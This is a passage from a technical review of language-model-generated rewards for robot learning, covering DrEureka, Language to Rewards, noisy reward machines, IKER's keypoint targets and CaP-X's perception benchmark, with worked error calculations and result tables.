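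The size of the advantage is also uncertain because the human baseline did worse in Text2Touch than in its original paper. Four of these settings also appear in AnyRotate, where Yang and colleagues averaged 1.26 rotations with nine of the same ten objects. In Text2Touch, the human baseline averaged 0.93 on those four, compared with 1.30 for GPT-4o, 1.31 for Gemini and 1.54 for DeepSeek-R1. Against the original figures, DeepSeek-R1 leads by about 23% and the other two are barely ahead. The generated rewards are at least competitive, despite being much shorter.

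The policies from generated rewards unexpectedly failed sooner in simulation but lasted longer on hardware. Field and colleagues suggest that the policies' faster movements made them sensitive to small changes in contact. Rigid-body contact in the simulator gives abrupt signals, whereas the real robot's soft fingertips give smooth ones that may leave time to regrip. The researchers did not test this hypothesis separately.

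### DrEureka: rewards and physics ranges for a real quadruped

Removing privileged inputs from the policy does not help if the simulated physics is wrong. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) had already extended Eureka to this problem by having GPT-4 choose the domain randomization as well as write the reward. Its main test was a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, running at 2 m/s.

They began by adding a safety instruction to the reward prompt. It states that the policy will run on a real robot, and it asks for a steady torso about 0.34 m high, smooth leg movements and joints that stay away from their limits. GPT-4's final reward multiplies its terms instead of adding them:

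R = e^(−|v − 2|) · e^(−5|h − 0.34|) · e^(−5g) · J · e^(−0.1Δa)

In this formula, v is forward speed, h is torso height, g measures how far the torso tilts, and Δa is the change from the last action. J is 1 if all joints are within their limits and 0 otherwise. A robot that runs at exactly 2 m/s with its torso 20 cm too low keeps at most 37% of the reward. The policy on the real Go1 receives joint angles, joint speeds, the direction of gravity and a history of observations and actions, but not forward speed or torso height.

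Without the safety instruction, GPT-4's reward produced a faster policy in simulation, at 1.83 m/s compared with 1.70 m/s for the policy trained with the instruction. The faster policy dragged a hip and three feet along the ground, and on the real robot it fell face-first at the starting line. The policy trained with the instruction ran at 1.21 m/s on the real robot, so choosing by simulated speed would have selected the wrong policy. Neither policy used domain randomization, so the improvement on hardware came from the reward.

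The next step measures how much physical variation this first policy tolerates, without any new training. The program changes one physics parameter at a time, keeps the others at their defaults and runs the policy. It records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds. For the Go1, it tested adding or removing up to 10 kg and kept a range of −5 to 5 kg, while the policy tolerated every friction value from 0 to 10. The program doesn't test combinations, so a policy that works with low friction and with extra weight might still fail when both occur together.

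GPT-4 then receives these ranges and selects narrower ones for training. In one example, it limited the friction range to 0.5 to 5, to cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt, and the range for added mass to −2 to 2 kg. Ma and colleagues generated 16 such configurations, trained policies with each and ran them on a 5 m track.

| Training setup | Real speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
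| Human-designed reward and randomization | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka reward, no randomization | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka reward, full tolerated ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka reward, random choices within the tolerated ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| DrEureka reward, GPT-4 choosing without the tolerated ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 configurations | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best configuration | 1.83 | 5.00 |

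When GPT-4 worked without the tolerated ranges, 15 of the 16 resulting policies moved so violently that the experimenters recorded zero for them, and many tripped the motors' power protection. On average, DrEureka was about 26% faster than the human design. The average is a fairer comparison than the best result, because the experimenters had to run all 16 configurations on the robot to find the best one.

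Another DrEureka experiment shows that training with a reward computed from simulator state doesn't always require a teacher policy that sees that state. A robot hand with 16 joints had to spin a cube, and GPT-4's reward used the cube's height, velocity and angular velocity. The policy received only the joint angles and their history, both in training and on hardware. The best DrEureka policy turned the cube 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, about one and a half turns, compared with 3.24 radians for the human-designed policy. The DrEureka policies averaged 4.67 radians and dropped the cube after 16 seconds on average, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20.

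The Go1 also learned to balance on a yoga ball. GPT-4's reward used the distance from the robot's feet to the top of the ball, which the policy did not receive. The simulator could model only a rigid ball, so the prompt stated that the real one was hollow and bouncy, and GPT-4 chose a wide range of bounciness for training. Although the reward was computed with an inaccurate ball, the behaviour transferred to the real one. In the lab, with a person holding a horizontal safety strap, the robot stayed on for 15.4 seconds on average.

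### When the sensors carry too little information

The student can infer a quantity it isn't given if its recent readings contain enough information. Yang and colleagues found no benefit in giving the policy the direction of gravity, and they suspect that the policy can already infer it from the history of joint readings and contact forces.

The object's exact pose was harder to recover. Without information about the object or the target, the student could not reach targets as accurately as the teacher, and the misses led it into situations outside its training data. The experimenters therefore loosened the tolerance for reaching a target from 0.15 to 0.25 during the student's training. The student then averaged 1.77 rotations in simulation, compared with 0.75 under the teacher's tolerance. Field and colleagues kept the looser setting in Text2Touch.

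Touch sensing greatly improved rotation on the physical hand. With the palm down and rotation about the y axis, a policy with only joint sensing completed 0.17 rotations, and one that also sensed whether each fingertip was in contact completed 0.25. Adding contact angles and forces raised this to 0.79. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the student's sensors, because Yang and colleagues credit part of the benefit to the teacher also having contact signals.

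These results show that imitation gets worse when information is missing. The papers don't test the extreme case Lee warns about, in which the readings contain no information about a fact the teacher relies on. If two situations produce identical readings, the student has to choose the same action in both, and the average squared loss is smallest when that action is the mean of the teacher's two actions.

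Suppose a teacher knows the water level in a cup and learns to tilt it as far as possible without spilling. In the earlier example, the limits were about 14° for the fuller cup and 45° for the emptier one. If both cups are equally common and the student cannot tell them apart, it learns to tilt either one to about 30°. The fuller cup then spills every time, even though the teacher never spilled and the reward was correct. More training would not help, but a force sensor in the wrist might, because the fuller cup weighs more.

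### No reward on the robot

Once the student is on hardware, the robot cannot compute most of the reward that shaped it. A hand that completes a turn gets no signal that it has done so, so the experimenters had to measure success themselves. Yang and colleagues counted rotations by hand, using tape on the objects as markers. Field and colleagues note that their tests needed a person to put dropped objects back in the hand, and they tested fewer hand orientations than AnyRotate partly to keep the work manageable. DrEureka's locomotion figures come from measurements on a track.

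The reward formulas imply fairly clearly that the robot cannot go on learning from the same reward on hardware, but none of the three papers tests this. All three deploy policies with fixed parameters. Of the terms in DeepSeek-R1's reward, the hand could compute only the one for good fingertip contact, which it can maximize by gripping the object and never turning it. Yang and colleagues similarly found in simulation that rewards for contact and stability could trap the policy in a firm grip with no rotation, so they phased those terms in gradually. The Go1 could compute three of the five factors in its reward, but it cannot compute the full product without speed and height.

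A robot can still learn from other measurements. Ma and colleagues also ran two older search methods that chose new randomization ranges based on how earlier policies performed on the real track, rather than on GPT-4's reward. Starting from the same tolerated ranges as GPT-4, these methods reached 1.46 and 1.28 m/s. They took 10 and 20 hours, compared with 3 for DrEureka, and required trials of unfinished policies that could have damaged the robot. For the hand, a camera following the tape markers could supply a similar signal, but someone would have to write the code to compute it and check its errors when the fingers hide the tape.

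## Language to Rewards: features from an object detector and a depth camera

The policies in the last section could run without a reward. Language to Rewards (Yu et al., Google DeepMind, June 2023) instead uses a planner, which needs feature values while the robot is operating. On a physical arm, the system gets these values by finding each object with a camera and copying its position into a simulator.

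### From an instruction to a reward

The system calls GPT-4 twice. In the first call, GPT-4 fills in a template that describes the motion in English, such as which object the hand should move close to and how high that object should end up. In the second, GPT-4 turns this description into calls to a short list of functions. Each function switches on a predefined reward term and sets its target. A planner called MuJoCo MPC then searches for the actions that maximize

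R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here s is the state and a is the action. Each rᵢ is the difference between some quantity and its target ψᵢ, and wᵢ is a weight. The function nᵢ is smallest when the difference is zero, and in these experiments it squares the difference.

For "lift the apple", GPT-4 wrote three lines for the physical robot:

| Line of code | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| `set_l2_distance_reward("gripper", "apple")` | Bringing the gripper to the apple |
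| `set_obj_z_position_reward("apple", 0.5)` | Raising the apple to 0.5 m |
| `set_sim2real_regularization_reward()` | Keeping the motion within what the hardware can do |

With the default weights that Yu and colleagues list for their simulated arm, the first two lines amount to

R = −5‖p_gripper − p_apple‖² − 10(z_apple − 0.5)²

where p is a position and z a height, both in metres. If the gripper is 10 cm from an apple at height zero, the penalties are 0.05 and 2.5. A 2 cm error in the apple's position would barely change that total, but the planner would still aim 2 cm to one side, as with the misplaced cup earlier.

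In Language to Rewards, GPT-4 refers to objects only by name, and the prompt instructs it not to calculate their positions. In Eureka, by contrast, the model writes its own arithmetic on simulator variables. Because the Language to Rewards code identifies objects by name, `"apple"` can refer to a stored pose in a simulation or to whatever a detector finds on a real table, without any change to the reward code. The disadvantage is that GPT-4 can use only the listed terms, none of which measures a spill, for example.

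Without the English description, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but left out the distance from the hand to the handle. The full system solved 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model called a fixed set of movement skills.

### From a camera image to a simulated apple

On the physical robot, the program computes an object's position in these steps:

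1. An open-vocabulary detector called F-VLM finds the object in the camera image and returns its pixels as a mask.
2. The program extracts the depth camera's 3D points behind the mask.
3. It removes outliers that might belong to the background. A mask that extends slightly past the apple's edge, for instance, will include a few points on the wall.
4. It looks at the remaining points from above and fits the smallest rectangle around them. The highest and lowest points give the vertical extent, which completes a 3D box.
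5. An AprilTag, a printed square marker that software can locate precisely, gives the position and tilt of the table surface.
6. The box supplies the state of the corresponding object in the simulator, where the planner works.

Kuo, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *F-VLM*, built the detector by keeping a pretrained vision-language model fixed and training only a small detection component on top. For each region of the image, F-VLM combines the scores from the model and the detection component. Because the fixed model has learned from a much wider vocabulary than detection datasets offer, the detector can find objects it was never trained to detect.

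The box is a rough substitute for a stored pose. A single camera captures only the near side of an object. If the camera is pointed horizontally at an apple 8 cm across, the visible points cover the front half, so the box is only 4 cm deep and its centre is 2 cm too close to the camera. The box is also always upright, because the program fits it from above, so it can't be used to tell an upright mug from an upside-down one, although "flip the object" was one of the simulated tasks.

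The marker can also introduce errors. If the software misjudges the marker's tilt by 1 degree, its estimate of the table's height is off by about 1 cm at a point 60 cm from the marker.

### Thirty attempts on the real arm

Yu and colleagues measured success on three tasks, with ten attempts at each. The robot picked up an apple in 70% of attempts, picked up a Rubik's cube in 70% and opened a drawer in 80%.

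Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. For 7 successes out of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%, and for 8 out of 10 it runs from 44% to 97%. A robot with a true success rate of 50% would succeed at least 7 times out of 10 about 17% of the time. The drawer's better result comes from just one more success. In simulation, each task had 500 trials, with 50 for each of ten generated rewards.

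Yu and colleagues also don't say how many of the eight failures came from the detector, the planner or the grip, so the results don't separate perception from the rest of the system. And they don't explain how they measured how far the drawer was open, which a box around an object doesn't directly provide.

The third line of the apple code was necessary because MuJoCo MPC sometimes found fast, dexterous movements that worked in simulation but were beyond the real hardware. The term penalizes gripper speeds above 0.3 and joint speeds above 0.7, presumably in metres and radians per second. It also encourages objects to move slowly and to match the gripper's speed when they are close to it. The last part controls the gripper's opening g, which is 1 when the gripper is open and 0 when it is closed. For a distance d between gripper and object, it adds

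0.4(g − 1) if d > 0.1, and 0.4g otherwise

so the planner keeps the gripper open until it is about 10 cm from the object and then closes it. The term helps produce a cleaner grasp, but it contains a "gripper near object" predicate of its own. For a fully open gripper, the value jumps from 0 to 0.4 when the estimated distance falls below 10 cm. An error in the box therefore affects both where the gripper goes and when it starts to close.

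### Random and constant errors near a threshold

Suppose a program defines "near" as less than 3 cm, the gripper is 4 cm from the cup, and each distance reading has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. About 16% of readings will fall below 3 cm and wrongly count as "near". If the program checks 100 independent readings and accepts the first "near", it will almost certainly trigger falsely, because the chance that all 100 readings stay above 3 cm is 0.84¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100 million.

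Requiring ten readings in a row below 3 cm nearly eliminates the problem, but it delays correct answers. When the gripper is at 2 cm, 84% of readings are correct, and it takes 29 readings on average to get ten in a row. Averaging ten readings is quicker, and the average has a standard deviation of 0.32 cm, so it falls on the correct side of 3 cm more than 99.9% of the time when the gripper is at either 2 or 4 cm.

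Neither method removes a constant error. The table also includes a badly calibrated camera that makes every distance 1 cm too short. The right answer is "not near" in every row, so the last three columns give the chance of a false "near".

| True distance | Error in each reading | One reading | Ten in a row, somewhere in 100 readings | Average of 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | Random only | 16% | Less than one in a million | Practically zero |
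| 4 cm | Random, and 1 cm too short | 50% | 4% | 50% |
| 3.5 cm | Random, and 1 cm too short | 69% | 54% | Practically 100% |

In the last row, averaging makes the result worse because it removes the random errors that sometimes produced the right answer by accident. An engineer can correct a constant error by comparing the camera's estimate with an independent measurement. For example, they can move the gripper to a point whose position the joint encoders give accurately, compare that position with the camera's estimate, and subtract the difference.

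### A hidden apple and the wrong apple

Occlusion, like calibration, can cause a constant error. As the gripper closes around the apple, it blocks the camera's view. If it hides the left half of an 8 cm apple, the mask covers only the right half, and the centre of the box moves 2 cm to the right. The estimated distance between the gripper and the apple can then grow just as the gripper arrives. If the mask includes part of the gripper, the box extends towards the gripper and the estimated distance is too small.

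When the gripper hides the apple completely, there may be no mask, and the program needs a rule for what position to return. It could return the last known position, but that would still be on the table after the robot lifted the apple, so the height feature would show no progress. It could instead assume that the apple moves with the gripper once the fingers have closed on something. That assumption fails if the apple slips out, so the program should also check that the fingers are still holding something.

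A program can reduce the problem by running the detector only once, before the arm moves. It will then miss any later movement of the apple, even if the gripper pushes it.

Matching the wrong object can cause much larger errors. If the detector labels a red ball 40 cm away as "apple", the program computes an accurate distance to the ball. The detector is likely to repeat the mistake in every later frame, so consistent readings don't show that the match is correct. If there are two apples on the table, the match may switch between them, and the distance can jump from 5 cm to 40 cm without anything moving. A program can catch such jumps by rejecting physically impossible movements, but this check won't catch a stable match to the wrong object.

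### Keeping a probability instead of a yes or no

A program can keep a probability and update it over time instead of turning each reading into a yes or no. Researchers have compared the two approaches using reward machines, which divide a task into stages and use predicates to decide when to move to the next stage and when to give a reward. For "pick up the cup, then put it on the shelf", the machine moves to the second stage when "holding the cup" becomes true. If the program wrongly marks that predicate as true, the robot may go to the shelf without the cup.

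Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, tested three ways of estimating the current stage. The first, thresholding, accepts whichever answer is more likely. The second updates a probability for each stage but treats every reading as independent evidence. The third estimates the stage from the whole history of observations, using a trained neural network in most tasks. The true reward was available during training, but the finished policy had to work from its own estimate of the stage.

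| Simulated task | Thresholding | Independent updates | Estimate from the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig up gold and deliver it | Digs at a worthless spot that it rates 60% likely to be gold, then leaves | Digs repeatedly at the same spot | Digs at several spots |
| Fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
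| Clean a kitchen, then leave | Goes in and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Does the chores |

Thresholding failed at the traffic light because the robot has only a forward-facing camera and can't see the light when reversing. The chance of red was usually below 50%, so the thresholded answer was "no violation" every time. Without thresholding, the probability still reflected the risk of a violation, and the policy learned to avoid that risk.

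Independent updates failed in the kitchen because they counted the same uncertainty again at every step. In the gold task, suppose a spot has a 30% chance of containing gold. The independent formula puts the probability of having found gold there at 0.3 after one dig, 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 after two, and 0.97 after ten. It should stay at 0.3, because digging again doesn't change whether the spot contains gold. Repeated images of the same half-hidden apple create the same problem. The ten-in-a-row rule also assumes independent errors, so the "less than one in a million" in the earlier table is far too optimistic for a camera that keeps making the same mistake.

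The whole-history method performed well on every task, close to a policy that knew the true stage. But outside the simple gold task, it needed training data labeled with the correct stage. Li and colleagues collected 2,000 simulated episodes per task for this. A simulator can label the data automatically, but on a real table someone has to label it or build a separate way to measure the stage.

In one of their tasks, a simulated robot car had to touch a pillar of a given colour, and the stage estimates were least certain near the distance threshold for touching. All three methods still learned the task, because the car could drive closer until there was little doubt. A gripper can also move closer. In the 3 cm example, moving from 4 cm to 1 cm leaves only a 2% chance that a random error puts the reading on the wrong side of the threshold.

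In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) later had the system learn the stages from noisy sensor readings and compute the reward from its stage probabilities. They also tested thresholding on a grid task of fetching coffee, with sensors whose detections were 80% reliable. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every detection, so the system learned nothing. Updating probabilities worked without a threshold to tune.

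The reliability of a detection also depends on how common the event is. In an example by Parac and colleagues, a coffee sensor gives the right answer 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present, but only 2 of the 108 grid cells contain coffee. When the sensor detects coffee, the probability that it is really there is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

The rest are false alarms from the many empty cells. A "gripper near cup" predicate would have the same weakness if the gripper spent only 2% of its time near the cup.

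Parac and colleagues' method also treats readings as independent. In the coffee example, three identical detections in the same cell raise the probability from 0.65 to 0.96 without any new information. This had little practical effect in their experiments, but long tasks caused more trouble. With 80% reliable sensors, the system learned to visit up to three places in order, but its performance started to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. These experiments, like Li and colleagues', used grids and simple simulated arenas, so the exact limits may not carry over to a robot arm. But many household tasks have at least five stages, and each one lowers the chance of finishing without a sensor error.

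### What has replaced F-VLM

Someone building this perception chain now would probably choose a newer model for the mask. Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) takes a short phrase such as "red apple" and marks every matching object in an image or video. Earlier SAM models, including the one Text2Reward used to outline its cubes, took clicks, boxes or masks as prompts. According to its ICLR paper, *SAM 3* doubles the accuracy of existing systems at marking every object that matches a given concept. Its successor, *SAM 3.1*, adds a shared memory for tracking several objects together. Coding agents have since used *SAM 3* in reward checks they wrote for real robots.

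Two of the changes in *SAM 3* address errors described above. A separate component determines whether the named object is in the image before the model locates it. This helps most with difficult negative cases, such as a request for an apple when the table has only a red ball. The model also tracks objects through a video and gives each one an ID, so a program can follow the same apple from frame to frame, though the program still has to choose the right apple at the start.

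The gripper remains difficult to segment. *RobotSeg* (2025) presents a segmentation model built for robots and compares it with SAM 3 on robot videos. SAM 3 could find robots from a phrase, but it was less suited to separating the gripper from the arm or keeping masks consistent during complex manipulation. Alternatively, a program can use the robot's joint encoders and known shape to compute which pixels the gripper should cover, then remove them before fitting the box.

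A newer model could also replace the box. *SAM 3D* (Malik et al., 2025) predicts an object's complete shape, texture and position from a single image, even when other things partly hide it. This could correct the 2 cm error that comes from seeing only the front of an apple, although the hidden side would be an informed guess. People preferred the look of its reconstructions to those of earlier methods by at least five to one, but this doesn't measure their error in centimetres, which matters for a 3 cm threshold.

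## IKER: features from numbered keypoints

Language to Rewards fits an upright box around an object, which gives the object's position but little information about which way it faces. That is enough for picking up an apple, but not for setting a shoe on a rack with the toe pointing the right way. Keypoints can supply the missing orientation. One keypoint fixes only a position. Two, such as a shoe's heel and toe, also fix the direction the shoe faces, and a third off the line through them fixes its orientation completely. A program can therefore specify any pose of a rigid object by listing target positions for three such points, without using angles.

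Patel, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this idea in Iterative Keypoint Reward (IKER), a system described in *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation*. The idea came from ReKep, one of several systems that used keypoints on real robots in 2024.

### Keypoints in KAGI and ReKep

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Affordance-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Visual Prompting*, used keypoints to reward a physical arm while it practised. Their method, KAGI, starts with one image from above and one from the side. A program draws numbered points on the objects, a grid over the top view and height lines over the side view. GPT-4o picks a point to grasp, a target point, and a sequence of grid squares and heights for the gripper to pass through. In each later frame, the program estimates the robot's position in the images and its distance d, in pixels, from the next waypoint. The reward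 is

r = 0.5(1 − tanh(0.02(d − 100)))

which is 0.98 at the waypoint, 0.5 at 100 pixels and 0.02 at 200 pixels. When a separate, fine-tuned VLM judges that the task is complete, the reward is 1 instead.

This reward needs only cameras, so the arm can learn from it without a simulator. After 30,000 steps of practice, the arm put a spatula on a plate in 65% of 20 trials, compared with 45% when it learned from the success judgement alone. For stacking small cubes, the rates were 45% and 25%, and for uncovering a cube under a cloth, both were 80%. By default, the waypoint feature measures the robot's position, not the object's. Except for the success judgement, an empty gripper that follows the path therefore scores almost as well as one carrying the spatula.

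Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReKep*, had GPT-4o write code about the points themselves. A vision model called DINOv2 helps find distinct parts of each object, such as a handle or a spout. The program numbers these parts on the image and gets their 3D positions from a depth camera. GPT-4o then writes cost functions, each of which counts as satisfied at zero or below. To bring a teapot's spout 10 cm above a cup, for example, the cost could be

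f = ‖p_spout − (p_cup + (0, 0, 0.10))‖

where p is a position in metres. About ten times a second, a numerical solver searches for gripper poses that satisfy the constraints. GPT-4o can thus specify a rotation through arithmetic on positions, and the solver works out the rotation itself.

ReKep succeeded in 44% of real trials across seven tasks, and in 69% when people supplied the constraints. For pouring tea, it succeeded in 3 out of 10 trials, and in 8 out of 10 with constraints from people. Tracking the points caused the largest share of errors, because objects and grippers often hid the points from the cameras.

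### From a scanned object to a reward

ReKep's solver assumes that an object moves only when the gripper holds it, so it cannot plan a push. IKER keeps the numbered image but trains a policy in a simulated copy of the scene, where the robot can learn to push as well as carry.

A person first films each movable object while turning it to show every side. BundleSDF converts the video into a mesh, a 3D model of the object's surface. FoundationPose then estimates the object's pose in the real scene, and the program places the mesh at that pose in the simulator. For the table and the rack, the program builds meshes from the depth cameras' 3D points.

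The program marks keypoints at the ends of each movable object's axes and spreads others evenly over the rack. It draws their numbers on a camera image and removes points that overlap. GPT-4o receives this image, the instruction, and the images and code from earlier steps. The prompt doesn't specify which numbers belong to which object, so GPT-4o has to infer this from the image. GPT-4o then writes a Python function that returns which points should move, where each should end up, and whether the robot should grasp or push.

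GPT-4o's code supplies only the targets. The system turns them into a reward with a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it rewards or penalizes |
|---|---|
| Gripper-to-object distance | Bringing the gripper close to the object |
| Direction | Moving the keypoints towards their targets |
| Alignment | Having the keypoints close to their targets |
| Success bonus | Keeping the average distance between keypoints and targets below a threshold for a number of time steps |
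| Penalty | Excessive movement, dropping the object or using too much force |

The policy receives the poses of the gripper and the object, the current keypoints and the targets. Training takes about five minutes per step of the task. On the real robot, FoundationPose estimates the object's pose from the cameras, and the program uses that pose to calculate the current positions of the keypoints marked on the mesh.

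As a result, the robot could compute the first four terms on hardware, but the force penalty would need a force measurement. The hand in Text2Touch could compute only one small part of its reward. Patel and colleagues nevertheless used IKER's reward only in simulation and did not train the policy further on the robot.

### Putting a pair of shoes on a rack

In the paper's main example, the instruction is to place two shoes on a rack, but a shoe box is in the way. Points 1–4 are on the box, 5–8 on the left shoe, 9–12 on the right shoe, and the rest on the rack. GPT-4o wrote these targets, one step at a time:

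| Step | Targets |
|---|---|
| Push the box | Points 1–4 each move 10 cm to the left |
| Place the left shoe | Point 5 goes to rack point 16 and point 6 to rack point 15; points 7 and 8 go 5 cm forward of rack point 15, one 5 cm to the right and the other 5 cm to the left |
| Place the right shoe | Points 9–12 each go 10 cm to the right of the matching point on the left shoe |
| Finish | None; the code sets `done = True` |

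The right shoe's targets depend on where the left shoe landed, so the shoes should still form a pair even if the left one is slightly out of place. The code for this step mistakenly names the object `"left_shoe"`, although the point numbers belong to the right shoe.

The targets need not match the shape of the shoe. Suppose the left shoe is 28 cm long, with point 6 at the heel, point 5 at the toe, and points 7 and 8 halfway along the sides. Suppose the two rack points are also 28 cm apart. If the heel and toe are exactly on target, the side points are 9 cm too far forward, and the average distance is 4.5 cm. Moving the shoe back by up to 9 cm brings the side points closer to their targets but moves the heel and toe away from theirs by the same amount, so the average stays at 4.5 cm. A reward based on this average would not favour any position within those 9 cm.

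GPT-4o can correct some errors because it receives a new image after each step. In one trial, the left shoe landed too far from the right one, and GPT-4o added a step to push it closer. In another, the robot failed to grasp a large book, so GPT-4o had it push the book to the side first.

Patel and colleagues ran the full sequence ten times. The robot moved the box in eight attempts, got as far as placing one shoe in five, and finished in four. VoxPoser, an earlier system that plans motions from code written by a language model, reached the same stages five, one and zero times, although the experimenters had given it the objects' true locations and the complete plan.

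### Keypoints compared with poses

Patel and colleagues also tested a version in which GPT-4o writes the target as a pose made up of three coordinates and three angles (roll, pitch and yaw). For comparison, people wrote targets for both versions. Each simulated result covers 1,280 trials, and each real-world result covers ten. Each table cell gives the success rate with keypoints, then with poses.

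| Task | Human targets, simulation | Human targets, real robot | GPT-4o targets, simulation | GPT-4o targets, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a shoe | 94.5% / 93.8% | 80% / 90% | 77.8% / 35.3% | 70% / 30% |
| Push a shoe | 87.1% / 85.0% | 70% / 70% | 71.6% / 28.9% | 60% / 20% |
| Push a book | 90.1% / 91.4% | 80% / 70% | 67.9% / 37.4% | 60% / 30% |
| Reorient a book | 84.8% / 85.9% | 80% / 70% | 85.8% / 26.5% | 70% / 20% |

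With human-written targets, the two versions performed about equally well, with 31 and 30 successes in 40 real trials. With GPT-4o's targets, the keypoint version succeeded 26 times and the pose version only 10.

IKER calculates the keypoints from the estimated pose, so they contain no extra information about where the object is, and more accurate state cannot explain this difference. Patel and colleagues attribute it to GPT-4o's poor reasoning about rotations, and report that the pose version succeeded only in simpler cases where the object kept its orientation. The form in which a model receives the state therefore matters as well as its accuracy. Even a perfectly measured shoe pose can lead to a bad reward if the model has to write the correct yaw angle.

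The success test makes this explanation more plausible. A trial succeeds if the keypoints are within 5 cm of their targets on average. Assuming the 28 cm shoe is 10 cm wide, a shoe in the right place but turned by 30° has an average keypoint distance of 4.9 cm, which still passes. Small angle errors would therefore not have caused so many failures.

Rotation may not explain the whole difference, though. The numbered image also shows points across the rack, so GPT-4o can specify a free spot by writing "16". In the pose version, it has to give that spot as an offset from an object's position. A version with numbered locations on the rack and angles for the shoe would separate the two effects, but the experiment didn't include one.

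Later tests also found that VLMs have trouble with rotation. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed models two photographs of an object and asked about its rotation around the vertical axis. GPT-4o was 99% accurate at detecting whether the object had turned, but only 42% accurate at classifying the angle as small, medium or large, where guessing would give 33%. The newer GPT-5.4 reached 53% on the classification task, and people reached 89%. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) reports near-random results for 24 models on other kinds of orientation question.

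Some of the information about rotation does reach the models. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of three open models that estimated the rough angle better than the models' own answers did. Feeding such estimates back to the models as text raised their average score on the benchmark by 8 to 13 points. As with keypoints, changing the form of the information improved the results without a better camera.

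Other forms can work too. *Text-Guided 6D Object Pose Rearrangement via Closed-Loop VLM Agents* (2026) says that directly inferring a full 3D rotation is "nearly impossible" for current VLMs, but gets better results by having the model choose an axis and an angle in a feedback loop. In *T-Rex* (2025), by Chen, Li and colleagues, the VLM chooses a representation to suit the task. Moving a plush cat may need only its centre point, while standing it upright to face the camera needs a full pose.

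### Randomizing the copied scene

A scan captures an object's shape but not its weight or friction, and the estimated poses contain errors. Patel and colleagues therefore used domain randomization in training. They varied the objects' size by up to 20%, their friction from 0.3 to 1.8, and their mass and starting position, as well as the grasp. IKER uses a fixed list of ranges, whereas DrEureka has GPT-4 choose them.

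| Task | Simulation, without | Simulation, with | Real robot, without | Real robot, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a shoe | 96.4% | 94.5% | 50% | 80% |
| Push a shoe | 92.3% | 87.1% | 20% | 70% |

Randomization slightly lowered success in simulation but raised it from 7 to 15 out of 20 real-world trials. Without randomization, the robot often hit the rack while carrying a shoe, and when pushing, it crushed the shoe or let it slip out of line.

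### What still goes wrong

Many of the remaining failures come from the grasp. In simulation, the gripper follows a simple rule for where to hold the shoe. On the real robot, a program called AnyGrasp chooses the grasp, so the policy may have to carry the shoe at an angle that was rare in training.

GPT-4o also sometimes picks the wrong keypoints, or uses only one of an object's four. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (de Bakker, Hejna and colleagues, 2025) describes how using a single keypoint can fail when a robot hand is trained to follow keypoint paths. For placing a bottle on a plate, the VLM sometimes marked only one point, on the bottle's upper half. The policy often laid the bottle on its side, which brought the point closer to the plate and so maximized the reward. A single point could not specify that the bottle should be upright.

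Errors in the estimated pose shift all of an object's keypoints together, so their positions stay consistent with one another. De Bakker and colleagues used the same estimator and found it reliable only when nothing hid the object. Tracking errors were the most common cause of failure in their real-robot experiments.

### Scans, soft objects and liquids

IKER needs a mesh of every object it moves. Each mesh can be reused in later scenes, and de Bakker and colleagues needed only about three minutes per object with a scanning app, but a household contains many objects. Newer systems reduce this work. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) uses SAM 3 to find the objects in a reference image and SAM 3D to reconstruct their shapes. *CoEnv* (2026) makes meshes from a few images of each object and combines FoundationPose estimates from several cameras. In *WorldMirror* (2026), an agent builds the simulated scene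 from a video of a robot at work and a record of the robot's movements.

The objects also have to be rigid, because IKER computes all of an object's keypoints from a single pose. A single pose can't describe a folding towel, because its corners move separately. Keypoints can still work for objects that aren't rigid, as in *KUDA* (2025), where a VLM sets separate targets for the two ends of a rope. But the robot then has to track each point individually, which was the weakest part of ReKep.

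A liquid has no fixed point to mark as a keypoint. GPT-4o can write targets that keep a scanned cup upright, but these use the tilt proxy and share its weakness. ReKep's tea-pouring constraints also rely on this proxy. They refer to the spout, the handle and the cup, and use "the teapot must stay upright" to prevent spills.

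## CaP-X: the same code with exact state and with real perception

The systems described so far differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much worse a program performs when object positions come from cameras instead of a simulator. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring this by giving language models the same functions in two versions, one using simulator state and one using perception. The programs in CaP-X control the robot and do not compute rewards, so the results apply to reward programs only for the step that both share, which is finding a named object and returning its pose. Reward checks for a physical robot, such as those that coding agents write in a system called ENPIRE, depend on the same step.

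### One function with two sources

The core benchmark has seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking two cubes, restacking cubes, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, and two tasks for a pair of arms. Twelve language models wrote Python programs for these tasks, with 100 trials per task in each setting.

In setting S1, the call `get_object_pose("red cube")` returns the cube's true pose. In S2, the same call estimates the pose from colour and depth images, much as in Language to Rewards, and uses tools such as SAM 3 to find the cube. S3 and S4 also use perception, but they replace the ready-made functions with lower-level ones, and S4 also removes the usage examples. In Fu and colleagues' charts, average success falls at each step from S1 to S4. The drop from S1 to S2 is the most relevant here because only the source of the functions' values changes.

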